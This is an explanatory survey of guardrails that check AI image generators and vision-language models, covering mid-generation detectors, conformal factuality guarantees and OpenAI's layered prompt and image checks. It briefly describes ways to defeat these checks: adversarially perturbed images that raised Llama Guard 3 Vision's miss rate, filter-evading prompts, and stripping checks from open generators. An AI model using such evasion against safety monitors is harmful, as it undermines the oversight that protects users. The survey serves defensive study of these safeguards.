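SentGuard, the text guard by Yu and colleagues, can stop an answer after any sentence. On BeaverTails, it flagged 76% of the unsafe answers at the first sentence, 84% by the second and 93% by the sixth. Harm emerged more slowly on a test that includes models' written reasoning, where GPT-5.5 flagged 19% of the unsafe outputs at the first sentence and 89% by the sixth.

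A diffusion model revises the whole image at every step, so a shape that looks like a knife early on may become a candle. An early check therefore has to predict the final image, whereas SentGuard checks text that is already final. But the image checker needs no buffer to hold back unchecked parts, because the user sees nothing until the image is finished.

### Estimating the finished picture early

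The noisy latent halfway through generation is hard to classify, but a checker can estimate the clean latent from it. Flow-matching models learn from straight lines between random noise x₀ and a clean latent x₁. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the point on the line is

x_t = t × x₁ + (1 − t) × x₀

The direction of the line is the velocity, v = x₁ − x₀, and the network predicts it at every step. Rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the clean latent:

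x₁ ≈ x_t + (1 − t) × v

Suppose one number in the latent is −1 in the noise and 0.6 in the clean version. At t = 0.4 it is −0.36. The velocity is 1.6, so the estimate is −0.36 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.6, the clean value. If a diffusion model predicts noise instead, the program can make a similar estimate by removing all of the predicted noise at once. Neither calculation needs an extra run of the generator.

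In practice the network doesn't have the true velocity. Many clean pictures could have led to the same noisy latent, and the network predicts roughly their average. If nearly all of them have a bed on the left but the patterns on the blanket differ, the average has a bed on the left with a plain blanket. Early estimates therefore show the layout before the detail.

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, showed the same order in a different way. They forced a generator of bedroom pictures to include a particular window, then switched the control off at different points before the end. The window was still perfect when the last 5% of the process ran without control, but the thin bars between the panes disappeared when the last 30% did. With the last 60% uncontrolled, only the dark frame and its position remained,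 and with the last 90% uncontrolled, the generator drew a headboard there instead. They used a single random seed, but the result fits the theory.

Checking an image halfway through generation should therefore work better for detecting a naked body or a cartoon character than for counting hydrogen atoms or reading the small print on a newspaper page.

### How InGuard grades and changes a prompt

*InGuard*, the Alibaba system behind the RevGen benchmark, combines a check halfway through generation with two earlier steps. It covers sexual content, gore and RevGen's five controlled characters.

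Before generation, the text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings. In recent generators, this encoder is often a language model with several billion parameters. InGuard averages the embeddings and passes the result to a small network, which grades sexual content and gore from 0 to 5 and identifies any controlled character. The network gave the correct sexual-content grade for 93% to 94% of prompts, compared with 91% for mE5, a separate text classifier. It raised false alarms on 4% to 7% of harmless prompts, versus 8% for mE5. InGuard's network has at most 16 million parameters, far fewer than mE5's 282 million, but it gets most of its ability from the generator's encoder.

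InGuard blocks a prompt if the sexual-content grade is 5. For gore, it blocks at grade 2, 4 or 5, depending on the generator. Prompts with lower but still risky grades, and prompts with a controlled character, go to a component called SAGE. All other prompts go to the generator unchanged.

SAGE tries to remove the forbidden concept and keep the rest of the request:

1. It selects the relevant entries from a list of 34 concepts in English and Chinese, such as "Elsa" and her Chinese name. Their embeddings define the directions associated with the forbidden content.
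2. It replaces each token of the prompt in turn, encodes the prompt again, and measures how much of the result lies outside those directions. If replacing a token moves the prompt unusually far outside, that token probably carried the concept.
3. It blends the embedding p of each token with a version p̂ from which it has removed the forbidden directions:

new embedding = (1 − γ) × p + γ × p̂

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1, rises with the token's score, and equals 0.5 at the threshold. An earlier method, SAFREE, either replaces a token's embedding or leaves it unchanged, so a tiny difference in score can determine which happens.

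In a test on prompts that InGuard had flagged, SAGE made 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures safe, depending on the generator, compared with 21% to 58% for SAFREE. SAGE also changed the meaning of fewer harmless pictures (1.2% to 7.5%, compared with 2.6% to 10.0%). But the safe picture may not match the request, so someone who asks for SpongeBob at a computer may get a different character or an empty chair. SAGE also targets only one controlled character per prompt, so it may miss SpongeBob if he appears with Elsa.

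### The halfway check

SAGE leaves many pictures unsafe, so InGuard checks every picture again during generation. Its detector is an ordinary image classifier with a new first layer that accepts latents. It checks the estimated clean latent once, after 4 of 9 steps, 5 of 10 or 9 of 20, and stops the generator if it finds a violation.

The detector's average F1 was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower than when the same kind of classifier was run on finished pictures, so most of the information useful for detecting these three subjects is available halfway through generation.

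Stopping there saves 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps, but only for the pictures that the detector stops. If it stopped one request in a hundred, the operator would save about 0.5% of all steps. *InGuard* doesn't convert the saving into time or money, and the checks also take computation.

### Results on five generators

The comparison system is an outer guardrail that checks the prompt with mE5 and the finished picture with an image classifier. The safety rate is the share of all requests that end in a safe picture or a block. The disturbance rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks or whose pictures it changes in meaning. A request counts as harmless if both its prompt and the picture generated without the guardrail are harmless.

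| Generator | Safety rate: no guardrail | Safety rate: outer | Safety rate: InGuard | Disturbance: outer | Disturbance: InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

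InGuard's safety rate was 97.9% to 98.8%, about the same as the outer guardrail's, and it disturbed 57.5% to 73.5% fewer harmless requests.

About half of the pictures were safe without any guardrail, so the safety rates are higher than they would be for dangerous requests alone. InGuard released roughly 2% to 4% as many unsafe pictures as the generators would have produced without it.

The disturbance rate also leaves out an important group. Many prompts sound risky but lead to an acceptable picture, and the definition excludes them. InGuard's prompt grader flagged 35% to 47% of all requests whose unguarded picture was safe, mostly because of such prompts. Some of these users would get a refusal or an altered picture without counting as disturbed. (mE5 flagged about as many.)

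The two systems also use different thresholds. The outer guardrail treats a sexual-content grade of 3 as a violation, while InGuard blocks a prompt only at 5. A more permissive prompt filter might give the outer guardrail some of the same benefit. The results therefore support the complete system but don't show how much of the improvement comes from working inside the generator.

Qwen3.7-Plus, the VLM that labelled the character pictures, also supplied the ground-truth labels here and judged whether SAGE had changed a picture's meaning. Its labels were just over 98% accurate in the manual check, so nearly 2% could be wrong, which is about the same as the share of requests for which InGuard released unsafe pictures (1.2% to 2.1%). With that much labelling error, the differences in safety rate on four of the five generators are too small to be meaningful, and only the 1.6-point gap on FLUX.2-klein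 might be real.

InGuard's developers also built the test set, RevGen. A VLM wrote prompts in English and Chinese from pictures on the internet, and a language model added characters to some of them. The sexual prompts produced pornographic pictures 31% to 77% of the time, compared with 3% to 16% for an older benchmark, I2P, so RevGen is a more demanding test of an output check. But InGuard's training data came from the same process, with different source pictures, so its classifiers had learned from very similar prompts. The developers leave adversarial rewriting, hate and privacy to future work.

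### FlowGuard and CSTI

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several other detectors that work during generation. FlowGuard converts the intermediate latent into an approximate picture with a linear map, which is much simpler than the generator's decoder, and a visual safety classifier then inspects the picture. A human reviewer could inspect it too, but couldn't interpret the numbers that InGuard's detector uses.

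Li and colleagues' own detector, CSTI, skips the picture entirely. It uses a technique called classifier-free guidance, in which a generator runs its network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference. CSTI measures the difference between the two runs' internal activations:

D_t = H_t(with prompt) − H_t(without prompt)

It records the average and the typical size of this difference in each channel after steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. A linear classifier then turns these numbers into a risk score s. To set the threshold, CSTI compares s with the scores of n harmless prompts kept aside for this purpose:

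rank(s) = (1 + number of harmless scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

The method stops the generator if a request's rank among harmless prompts is at or below a chosen level. With 200 harmless prompts and a level of 0.075, it stops a request if no more than 14 of those prompts scored at least as high as the request. This is a form of conformal prediction, and it keeps the expected rate of false blocks at or below 7.5% if new harmless prompts resemble the 200.

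Li and colleagues tested CSTI on nudity and violence prompts, including some written to get past filters. The table gives the average share of unsafe prompts caught when each detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones.

| Generator | Best prompt filter | Best other detector during generation | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40% | 91% | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 40% | 87% | 95% |
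| SDXL | 42% | 84% | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 43% | 78% | 92% |
| Z-Image | 41% | 80% | 96% |

The wide gap between the prompt filters and the other detectors suggests that a disguised prompt becomes easier to recognise once the generator starts processing it. However, none of the three prompt filters is a current general-purpose language model, which might do better.

The scores count every unsafe prompt, even if its picture would have been safe, so they aren't comparable with InGuard's. For the table, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 300 harmless prompts they used to measure false blocks, so the false-block rate in real use could differ from 5%. Their main comparison leaves out InGuard and FlowGuard.

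CSTI cut the time taken by an intercepted request by more than 60%. However, it needs the run without a prompt, which some fast generators omit.

### Forcing a picture to meet a constraint

The detectors above can stop a picture but can't guarantee anything about the ones they pass. Gadginmath and colleagues aim for a guarantee by correcting the picture at every generation step. The deployer writes the constraint as a function h(x), which is zero or positive if the picture x is acceptable and negative otherwise.

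Random noise almost never meets the constraint, and forcing it to comply immediately would distort the picture. The method therefore starts with an allowance ε at least as large as the initial violation and shrinks it to zero by the last step. At each step, the picture has to satisfy

h(x) + ε ≥ 0

Suppose a pixel has to be nearly black. On a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), the target is −0.9, and the constraint is

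h(x) = 0.05 − (x + 0.9)²

If the pixel starts at 0.6, h is −2.2, so the allowance starts at 2.2. The pixel then has to stay below a limit that falls as follows:

| Progress | Allowance ε | Lightest permitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.20 | 0.60 |
| Halfway | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| Three quarters | 0.55 | −0.13 |
| End | 0 | −0.68 |

If the generator is already darkening the pixel fast enough, the program does nothing. Otherwise it adds the smallest correction that meets the condition

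b(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) × b(now)

where b is h + ε, Δt is the length of a step, and α controls how quickly b may fall. As long as αΔt is at most 1, b can't drop from a positive value to a negative one. At the end ε is zero, so b equals h and the finished picture meets the constraint.

Early corrections also change the generator's habits less. If u is the correction and g the noise level, each step adds at most

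‖u‖² × Δt / (2g²)

on average to a standard measure of how far the corrected pictures drift from the generator's usual ones. The same correction costs four times as much once the noise level has halved.

Gadginmath and colleagues tested a new method by requiring a region of 50 × 70 pixels to match a photograph of a window. The generator reproduced the window and drew a plausible bedroom around it. The corrections added about 13% to the running time, and the rest of the picture became about 10% less varied. In another experiment, the lower third of the picture had to be dark. The new method produced furniture there, while an older method, which moves the picture to the nearest acceptable one at every step, produced what looked like black tape.

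The proof applies to the exact condition, but the program solves an approximation that treats h as linear over each step. Gadginmath and colleagues observed no violations in their finished images, but they have no bound on how much the approximation errors could add up. The results are therefore strong empirical evidence, which is weaker than the guarantee that "provably" in the title suggests.

### Offensive meaning and lost exactness

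A retailer could use this method to put its exact logo in a corner or keep a margin blank for a legal notice. But nobody has a formula for whether a picture is degrading. Gadginmath and colleagues tried using CLIP scores and neural classifiers as h, but these failed several times. The classifier rated an unsafe picture as safe, so h stayed positive and the program made no correction. The proof guarantees only that h isn't negative, so a picture can still be offensive if h measures offensiveness incorrectly.

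Steering an image with a classifier could also raise the classifier's score without removing the offensive content. The program changes the image in whichever direction raises the score, and attackers use the same technique to make images that classifiers mislabel.

Constraints are also met less exactly when the generator works on latents. The constraint then becomes h(D(z)), where z is the latent and D is the decoder, and the program has to trace each correction back through the decoder. When Gadginmath and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a distinct patch appeared in the right place, but it was blurred and had the wrong colours. They attribute this to the decoder, which loses information and can turn different latents into almost the same picture.

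This explanation seems incomplete. D(z) is the finished picture, so if the final latent met the constraint, the picture would too. More likely, the final latent didn't meet it, either because no latent decodes to that exact window or because the decoder is too complicated for the straight-line approximation.

### Materials with measurable properties

Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025) had more success with latents in *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* because they chose properties that a program can measure. Their method decodes the latent during generation, measures how far the resulting picture violates the constraint, and repeatedly adjusts the latent until the violation is small enough.

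In the first experiment, a program generated microscope pictures of porous materials, in which dark pixels represent pores. Porosity is the number of pixels with a value below zero. If there are too few, the program can darken the remaining pixels that are closest to zero. The finished pictures met the porosity targets exactly. When a model received the target only in its prompt, 31.6% of its pictures came within 10% of it.

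The porosity constraint is easier to satisfy because many arrangements of pores give the same total, whereas the window experiment fixed the colours of 3,500 pixels. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

Zampini and colleagues also claim a certificate for porosity, arguing that the problem is convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable pictures is also acceptable. But requiring a fixed number of dark pixels is not a convex constraint. For example, a picture with pixels −1 and 1 and another with pixels 1 and −1 each have one dark pixel, but their average has none. The exact porosity is therefore an experimental result, not a proven one.

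In another experiment, they designed materials that should deform in a particular way under pressure. No simple formula gives this property, so the program sent ten slightly altered shapes to an engineering simulator and used the results to choose the next correction. Five rounds took about two and a half minutes, a wait that an engineer might accept but few chatbot users would. The average squared error was 1.4, compared with 6.4 for the best earlier method, and the share of physically invalid shapes fell from 20% to 5%.

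The method did less well when it had to rely on a classifier. Zampini and colleagues trained one to distinguish Mickey Mouse, whom they treated as protected, from Jerry, the mouse from *Tom and Jerry*. The program moved pictures that resembled Mickey towards Jerry. This correction reduced the share of pictures containing Mickey from 33% to 10%, which is useful, but a guardrail with that failure rate would still need a check on the finished picture.

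### Access to the generator

A company that generates images through another company's API can't use any of these methods, because it receives only the finished pixels. InGuard needs the text embeddings and the predicted velocity, CSTI needs activations from inside the network, and the constraint methods have to change the picture or latent between steps. The company that runs the generator has this access. So does anyone who downloads an open generator, but they can also remove the check.

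The methods differ in how much retraining they need. The barrier method needs none if the deployer can write h as a formula. CSTI needs a new linear classifier for each generator and each forbidden concept, but 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless examples are enough to train it. InGuard needs a new prompt grader, a new latent detector and new thresholds for each generator. At the speeds reported in *InGuard*, generating 50,000 training examples on one graphics card would take about 69 hours for Z-Image-Turbo and 16 days for HunyuanImage-2.1. With preliminary training on ordinary photographs, 5,000 examples gave about the same accuracy on Z-Image-Turbo as 20,000 without it.

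Changing the policy also takes a lot of work. To add a sixth controlled character to InGuard, an operator would have to collect new labelled examples and retrain the classifiers for every generator it runs. A guard that checks finished images against a written policy may need only a new sentence in that policy, and it can check images from any generator.

An operator that runs its own generator can check images both during generation and afterward. InGuard runs its last check with about half of the generation steps remaining, so a classifier on the finished image could catch details that appear later, although it would also wrongly block some additional images.

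## Checking what vision models say or mark about an image

A vision model can also describe an input picture or mark something in it. An app for blind people might read aloud a VLM's description of a photograph, and a hospital might use another model to outline a growth in a scan. A VLM's answer is easier to check than a generated picture, because a program can split the text into claims and compare each one with the input picture.

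The image can only be used to check claims about what is visible. A photograph can show that a bottle of wine is on the table, but the guardrail would need an outside source to check the price, just as FActScore uses one to check facts.

### One answer in five claims

Suppose a blind user photographs a cooker, and the VLM answers: "A red kettle is on the gas hob. Two burners are lit, and a tea towel hangs from the oven door." Only one burner is lit. A language model splits the answer into five atomic claims, and a scoring method rates how well the photograph supports each one, from 0 to 1. The guardrail keeps claims that score above 0.90. The scores here are invented.

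| Claim | Correct? | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a kettle on the hob | yes | 0.98 | keep |
| The kettle is red | yes | 0.95 | keep |
| The hob uses gas | yes | 0.93 | keep |
| Two burners are lit | no | 0.71 | delete |
| A tea towel hangs from the oven door | yes | 0.88 | delete |

The language model then joins the remaining claims into "A red kettle is on the gas hob." This sentence has no errors, but it omits the towel and, more seriously, the fact that a burner is lit.

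### Calculating the threshold

A developer could choose 0.90 by trial and error, or use conformal prediction to calculate a threshold that meets a chosen error level. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this method to text and called the result conformal factuality. They count an answer as correct only if the reference supports every claim left in it.

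Suppose the developer will accept a false claim in at most 10% of answers, and has 99 answers in which people have labelled every claim as true or false. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, which would be 0.71 for the answer about the cooker. An answer with no false claims gets 0.
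2. Sort the 99 numbers from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 90th number as the threshold, and keep only the claims in new answers that score above it.

For n labelled answers and an error level α, the position in the list is

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

This works because a new answer's number, once added to the list, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places if the answer comes from the same source as the others. The number therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the threshold removes all of the answer's false claims. The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, but the threshold would then have to delete nearly everything.

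The guarantee holds only on average. If 80% of the photographs show daylight scenes and the rest show night scenes, the overall rate reaches 90% when 97% of the answers about daylight scenes are correct but only 62% of those about night scenes are. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of labelled examples. For one particular set of 99, the true rate would typically be within about three percentage points of 90%.

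New photographs also have to resemble the labelled ones. A threshold calculated from photographs of kitchens comes with no guarantee for X-rays, or for answers from an updated version of the VLM.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers from GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by generating five more answers and counting how many contained it. For biographies, the share of fully correct answers rose from about 25% to about 80%, and around half of the claims remained. For mathematics problems, it rose by about 15 percentage points, with only 10% of the steps removed. They also tried a looser method that guaranteed only that a chosen share of the remaining claims would be correct, but it brought little benefit.

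### Photographs, X-rays and invoices

*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to VLMs with a system called ConfLVLM. The team used 500 everyday photographs, 500 chest X-rays and 500 scanned invoices, with 400 of each for calibration and 100 for testing. GPT-4o labelled the claims. For the X-rays, it could compare the claims with the doctors' reports instead of interpreting the scans itself.

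They tried scores from inside the VLM and from a separate model. One internal score measures how much the picture raises the probability of the claim's words:

score = log [p(claim | prompt, picture) / p(claim | prompt)]

A low value suggests that the claim came more from language patterns than from the picture. The external score is the similarity between the claim's embedding and the picture's, computed with CLIP or a model trained on medical images or documents. With external scores, the system generally kept more claims about X-rays and invoices.

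For LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM, ConfLVLM reduced the share of photograph descriptions with at least one error from 87.8% to 10.2%. It deleted 95.3% of the false claims, but the published results imply that it also deleted roughly nine in ten of all LLaVA's claims. Deleting the same number at random would have removed about nine in ten of the false ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the results imply that ConfLVLM deleted about 84% of all claims and 85% of the false ones, so CLIP's scores were almost useless for identifying that model's false claims. The guarantee held only because so little of the text was left.

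A developer can keep more of a report by tolerating some errors. Li and colleagues gave each error a number of points and set the threshold to limit the total. On X-rays, raising the limit from 0 to 3 points more than halved the share of reports left empty. But a direct contradiction of the doctor's report adds 3 points, so a report with one contradiction would count as acceptable. Omissions add no points, even if the guardrail deletes a correct finding of pneumonia.

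### Asking the model about its own claims

Better scores would let the guardrail delete less. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) takes two scores from the VLM that wrote the answer. The first compares the hidden states of the VLM's last four layers with those of the eight layers before them, because earlier research had linked false claims to changes in these late layers. The second is the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when the VLM is asked whether the claim is true of the picture. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* uses the same kind of score for policy rules.

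The second score was much better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. For LLaVA's descriptions of photographs, its area under the curve was 0.819, compared with 0.631 for CLIP, 0.611 for the probability of the claim's words, and 0.556 for the comparison of layers.

In one example, LLaVA described a pizza on a table, and the calibrated threshold was 0.940. The guardrail correctly deleted an invented person in the background, who scored 0.385, but it also deleted a real wine glass, which scored 0.927.

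Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs, on pictures of birds, cars and dogs, and on invoices. The table compares two of the scores at the same target. An answer is empty if the guardrail deleted every claim in it.

| VLM and task | Empty answers, word probability | Empty answers, yes-or-no question | Average wrong share, yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, photographs | 74% | 25% | 5.4% |
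| Llama 3.2 Vision, photographs | 64% | 13% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | 12% | 0% | 3.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, birds, cars and dogs | 83% | 78% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, invoices | 92% | 40% | 7.5% |

The yes-or-no question left fewer empty answers in every row, but 78% empty is still too many for a product that identifies birds. The guardrail never left an empty answer when the newer Qwen3-VL described the photographs, but about 88% of the claims it deleted from that model's answers were correct. The published scores imply that the guardrail kept roughly a quarter of LLaVA's claims about photographs and at least 40% of Qwen3-VL's.

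The target is 10%, but Atabuzzaman and colleagues guarantee only that the average wrong share is at most 17%, with 90% confidence. The guarantee is looser than the target because it corrects for the chance that one of up to 20,000 candidate thresholds in the calibration data looks safe by luck. The measured rates are far lower because the method also requires a safety margin. With 400 labelled answers, it accepts a threshold only if the average wrong share in those answers is at most about 4.6%.

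### Errors per answer and errors per claim

ConfLVLM and IntroConformal limit different error rates. ConfLVLM, with no tolerance for errors, limits the share of answers that contain any false claim. IntroConformal limits the average share of false claims per answer after deletion.

Suppose the guardrail releases 100 answers with ten claims each, and one claim in every answer is false. The average share of false claims per answer is 10%. If the 100 false claims were all in ten answers instead, the average would still be 10%, but 90 answers would be fully correct. A deployer whose users act on the whole answer, such as doctors reading a report, should probably limit the share of answers that contain any error.

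IntroConformal's 5.4% for LLaVA is therefore not comparable with ConfLVLM's 10.2%, although Atabuzzaman and colleagues put the two in the same column. In their one comparison using the same measure, 91% of answers were free of errors with IntroConformal and 90% with ConfLVLM, a difference of one answer on 100 test photographs. Woodpecker, an earlier correction method without a guarantee, reached 41%.

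Both systems count an empty answer as free of errors. According to Atabuzzaman and colleagues, ConfLVLM emptied 57% of LLaVA's answers about photographs. If 10.2% of all answers still contained an error, then about 24% of the non-empty answers did. A developer who wants at most one in ten non-empty answers to contain an error would have to calibrate for that rate separately.

The guarantees also depend on the labels. GPT-5.4 labelled the claims about birds, cars, dogs and invoices for IntroConformal, and one human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of 372 labels. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues randomly flipped 15% of the labels for LLaVA's photographs, the error rate didn't rise, but the share of empty answers went from 25% to 77%. Random mistakes make the calibration data look worse than it is, so the threshold goes up. A labeller that consistently overlooked one kind of error would be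 more dangerous, because the threshold could be too low.

### Safety guards for answers about pictures

A VLM's answer can be correct and still break a content policy, for instance by explaining how to use a weapon shown in a photograph. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) adapts Llama Guard to conversations about images by adding the image to its input. The guard also flags answers that name a real person from a photograph, whether or not the name is right.

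On Meta's internal test, Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 8.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones. When it checked only the question and the picture, it missed 37.7% of the harmful cases. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user asking "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects. The meaning depends on which object the user wants, and the answer usually makes that clear.

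Checking the answer was also harder to defeat than checking the prompt. When Chi and colleagues slightly altered an image's pixels to deceive the guard, it missed 70% of harmful prompts, up from 21%, but only 22% of harmful answers, up from 6%. The guard apparently relies mainly on the text of the answer, which the attacker can't edit directly.

Llama Guard 3 Vision is now old, and newer designs can check an answer while the VLM writes it. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a small network that reads the VLM's hidden states and gives each token a risk score. It doesn't need a second large model, and it added 0.82% to 2.26% to the running time of a VLM with 122 billion parameters. On two sets of answers about pictures, its best version had an average F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.505 for Llama Guard 4. Of the unsafe answers it caught across the tests of answers, 86% crossed the risk threshold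 within the first tenth of their length. These are Alibaba's own results, and the method requires access to the VLM's hidden states.

### Enlarging a mask until it covers the object

Conformal prediction can also limit how often a mask misses part of an object. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) does this by adding a margin around the mask. A program grows the mask outwards in steps, each adding the pixels directly next to it. For each labelled image, it counts the steps needed to cover at least 99% of the object's true pixels. With 99 labelled images and a 10% error level, the developer again takes the 90th-smallest count and grows every new mask by that many steps.

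They tested this on images of polyps, which are growths in the bowel. At a target of 90%, the enlarged masks covered enough of the polyp in 89.8% of the images, averaged over 36 random splits of the data. That difference is well within the variation between splits. The masks grew to 1.78 times their original size on average. Covering 99.9% of the polyp's pixels in 95% of the images required masks 4.84 times the original size, and a surgeon might not find a region that large very useful.

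The method needs only the finished mask, so it also works with software from another company. But if the model misses a polyp entirely, there is no mask to enlarge. Missing a second polyp far from the first is nearly as bad, because only an enormous margin would reach it.

The program can enlarge a box by moving each of its four edges outwards. *TriCCOT* (2026), which describes a system for recognising objects in space, calculates a separate correction for each edge and gives each a quarter of the permitted error. At a 10% error level, each edge may fall short in up to 2.5% of cases, so the box cuts off part of the object in at most 10%. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) found a uniform margin more efficient for its detectors. Separate corrections probably help more when a detector's boxes are consistently off in one direction.

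A mask that covers a whole object may still fit it loosely. For example, a mask that contains a farmer's field might also include part of the next field. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) therefore produces several candidate masks, with a guarantee that at least one usually fits well, but a person or program then has to choose between them. The coverage rate is also an average over all kinds of objects, so, as *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains, a developer who wants the same rate for bicycles as for cars has to calibrate each class separately.

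Sometimes a mask that is too large is more dangerous than one that is too small, for example when it guides a cutting machine. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) shrinks the mask until wrongly included pixels make up no more than, say, 5% of the original mask, at a chosen level of confidence. This is similar to deleting doubtful claims from a text.

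### Inputs unlike the labelled examples

The guarantees on margins and thresholds no longer hold if the camera, the hospital or the subject changes. A runtime monitor is meant to detect such changes. It compares each input with familiar ones and withholds the model's output if the input looks too different. Li and colleagues suggest adding such a detector to ConfLVLM for images outside its domain.

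The image-embedding method by Ding and colleagues could serve as a monitor, but it let through about 23% of the unfamiliar pictures in their ImageNet test. A monitor with that error rate would catch many unsuitable inputs but wouldn't restore the guarantee. It also checks only whether an image is unfamiliar, and a VLM can misread an ordinary photograph.

### Why deletion fails for a generated picture

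Conformal factuality works because removing one claim from a list can't make another claim false. An empty answer contains no false claims, so some threshold always removes every false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto also assume that the language model adds nothing when it joins the remaining claims. Shrinking a mask is similarly safe, since removing a pixel can't create a false positive elsewhere.

Parts of a generated picture can't be deleted safely in this way. Removing an extra flame from a hob means repainting that area, which may distort a pan or leave the flame's reflection on the kettle, so a higher threshold doesn't reliably give a safer result. Blocking the whole picture is the only removal that is certain to be safe.

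Conformal prediction can still help with that decision by limiting how often a guardrail misses a violation. Mossina and Friedrich base their proof on a loss that is 1 if a mask fails the requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and missed violations can be scored the same way. Suppose a developer has 99 pictures that break the policy and a classifier that gives each a risk score. If the guardrail blocks everything at or above the tenth-lowest score, it will miss at most 10% of similar violations on average. CSTI, the detector that works during generation, uses the same kind of calculation to limit false blocks.

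The bound wouldn't cover a new kind of violation, and a poor classifier could meet the bound only by blocking many harmless pictures. Automatic repair would weaken it further. If the generator keeps producing violations and each has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one reaches the user in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To keep that total below 10%, the developer would need to lower the permitted miss rate to 2% per attempt. The developer would also need to include repaired pictures among the labelled examples.

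## How deployed systems combine the checks and how well they work

Companies that run image generators usually chain several checks together, because one check can catch what another misses. OpenAI describes its chain in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Its newest image generator, Images 2.6, was released on 4 November 2026, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026), and has a card listed in *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of these reports. Images 2.0 (April 2026) and Images 2.5 (September 2026) each built on the previous version's safeguards, so Images 2.6 probably runs much the same checks in the same order. The Images 2.5 card describes that version's checks step by step.

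### From the request to the finished picture

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a neighbour and asks for a picture of "this man being arrested outside a bank". According to OpenAI, such a request faces three checks:

1. A language model reads the request before it goes to the generator, and refuses it if it breaks the policy.
2. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks the text and any uploaded picture.
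3. If the generator runs, the same safety reasoning model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

A block at any stage ends the request.

The first check might let this request through, because a sentence about an arrest could belong to a crime novel. The photograph is also harmless on its own, but combining the two produces a fabricated and compromising picture of a real person. The 2.5 system therefore analyses the uploaded picture and the prompt together to detect malicious edits, a step that the 2.0 card doesn't list.

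The last check is for anything the generator adds that the user didn't request. For example, a user may ask for a picture of a neighbour standing outside a bank, and the generator may put him in handcuffs.

Uploads can also contain child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* describes two checks for it. One compares pictures with hashes of known material, and the other uses a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for new material.

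The safety reasoning model also applies a biological-risk policy that OpenAI wrote specifically for images. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts for infographics about dangerous substances, a bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI then tested the monitor on 772 such images. It reports precision and recall comparable to those of its text systems but gives no figures.

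OpenAI evaluated Images 2.5 on tests designed for language models by having the generator write its reasoning and answer in an image. Neither of the two 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, reached the company's "High" threshold for biological or cyber capability, but OpenAI kept the stricter biological safeguards.

### How much each layer catches

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) measures the prompt check and the image check separately. OpenAI generated pictures from prompts designed to produce violations, and a separate AI grader judged each picture ten times to reach a consensus. OpenAI counted how many violating pictures each check would have stopped. It did this for the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it draws.

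| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, the prompt layer alone would have released 156 violating pictures and the image layer alone 87, but together they released 27. If the layers' errors were unrelated, about 20 would have passed both, so the layers seem to share few weaknesses. This is good evidence for checking the output as well as the prompt.

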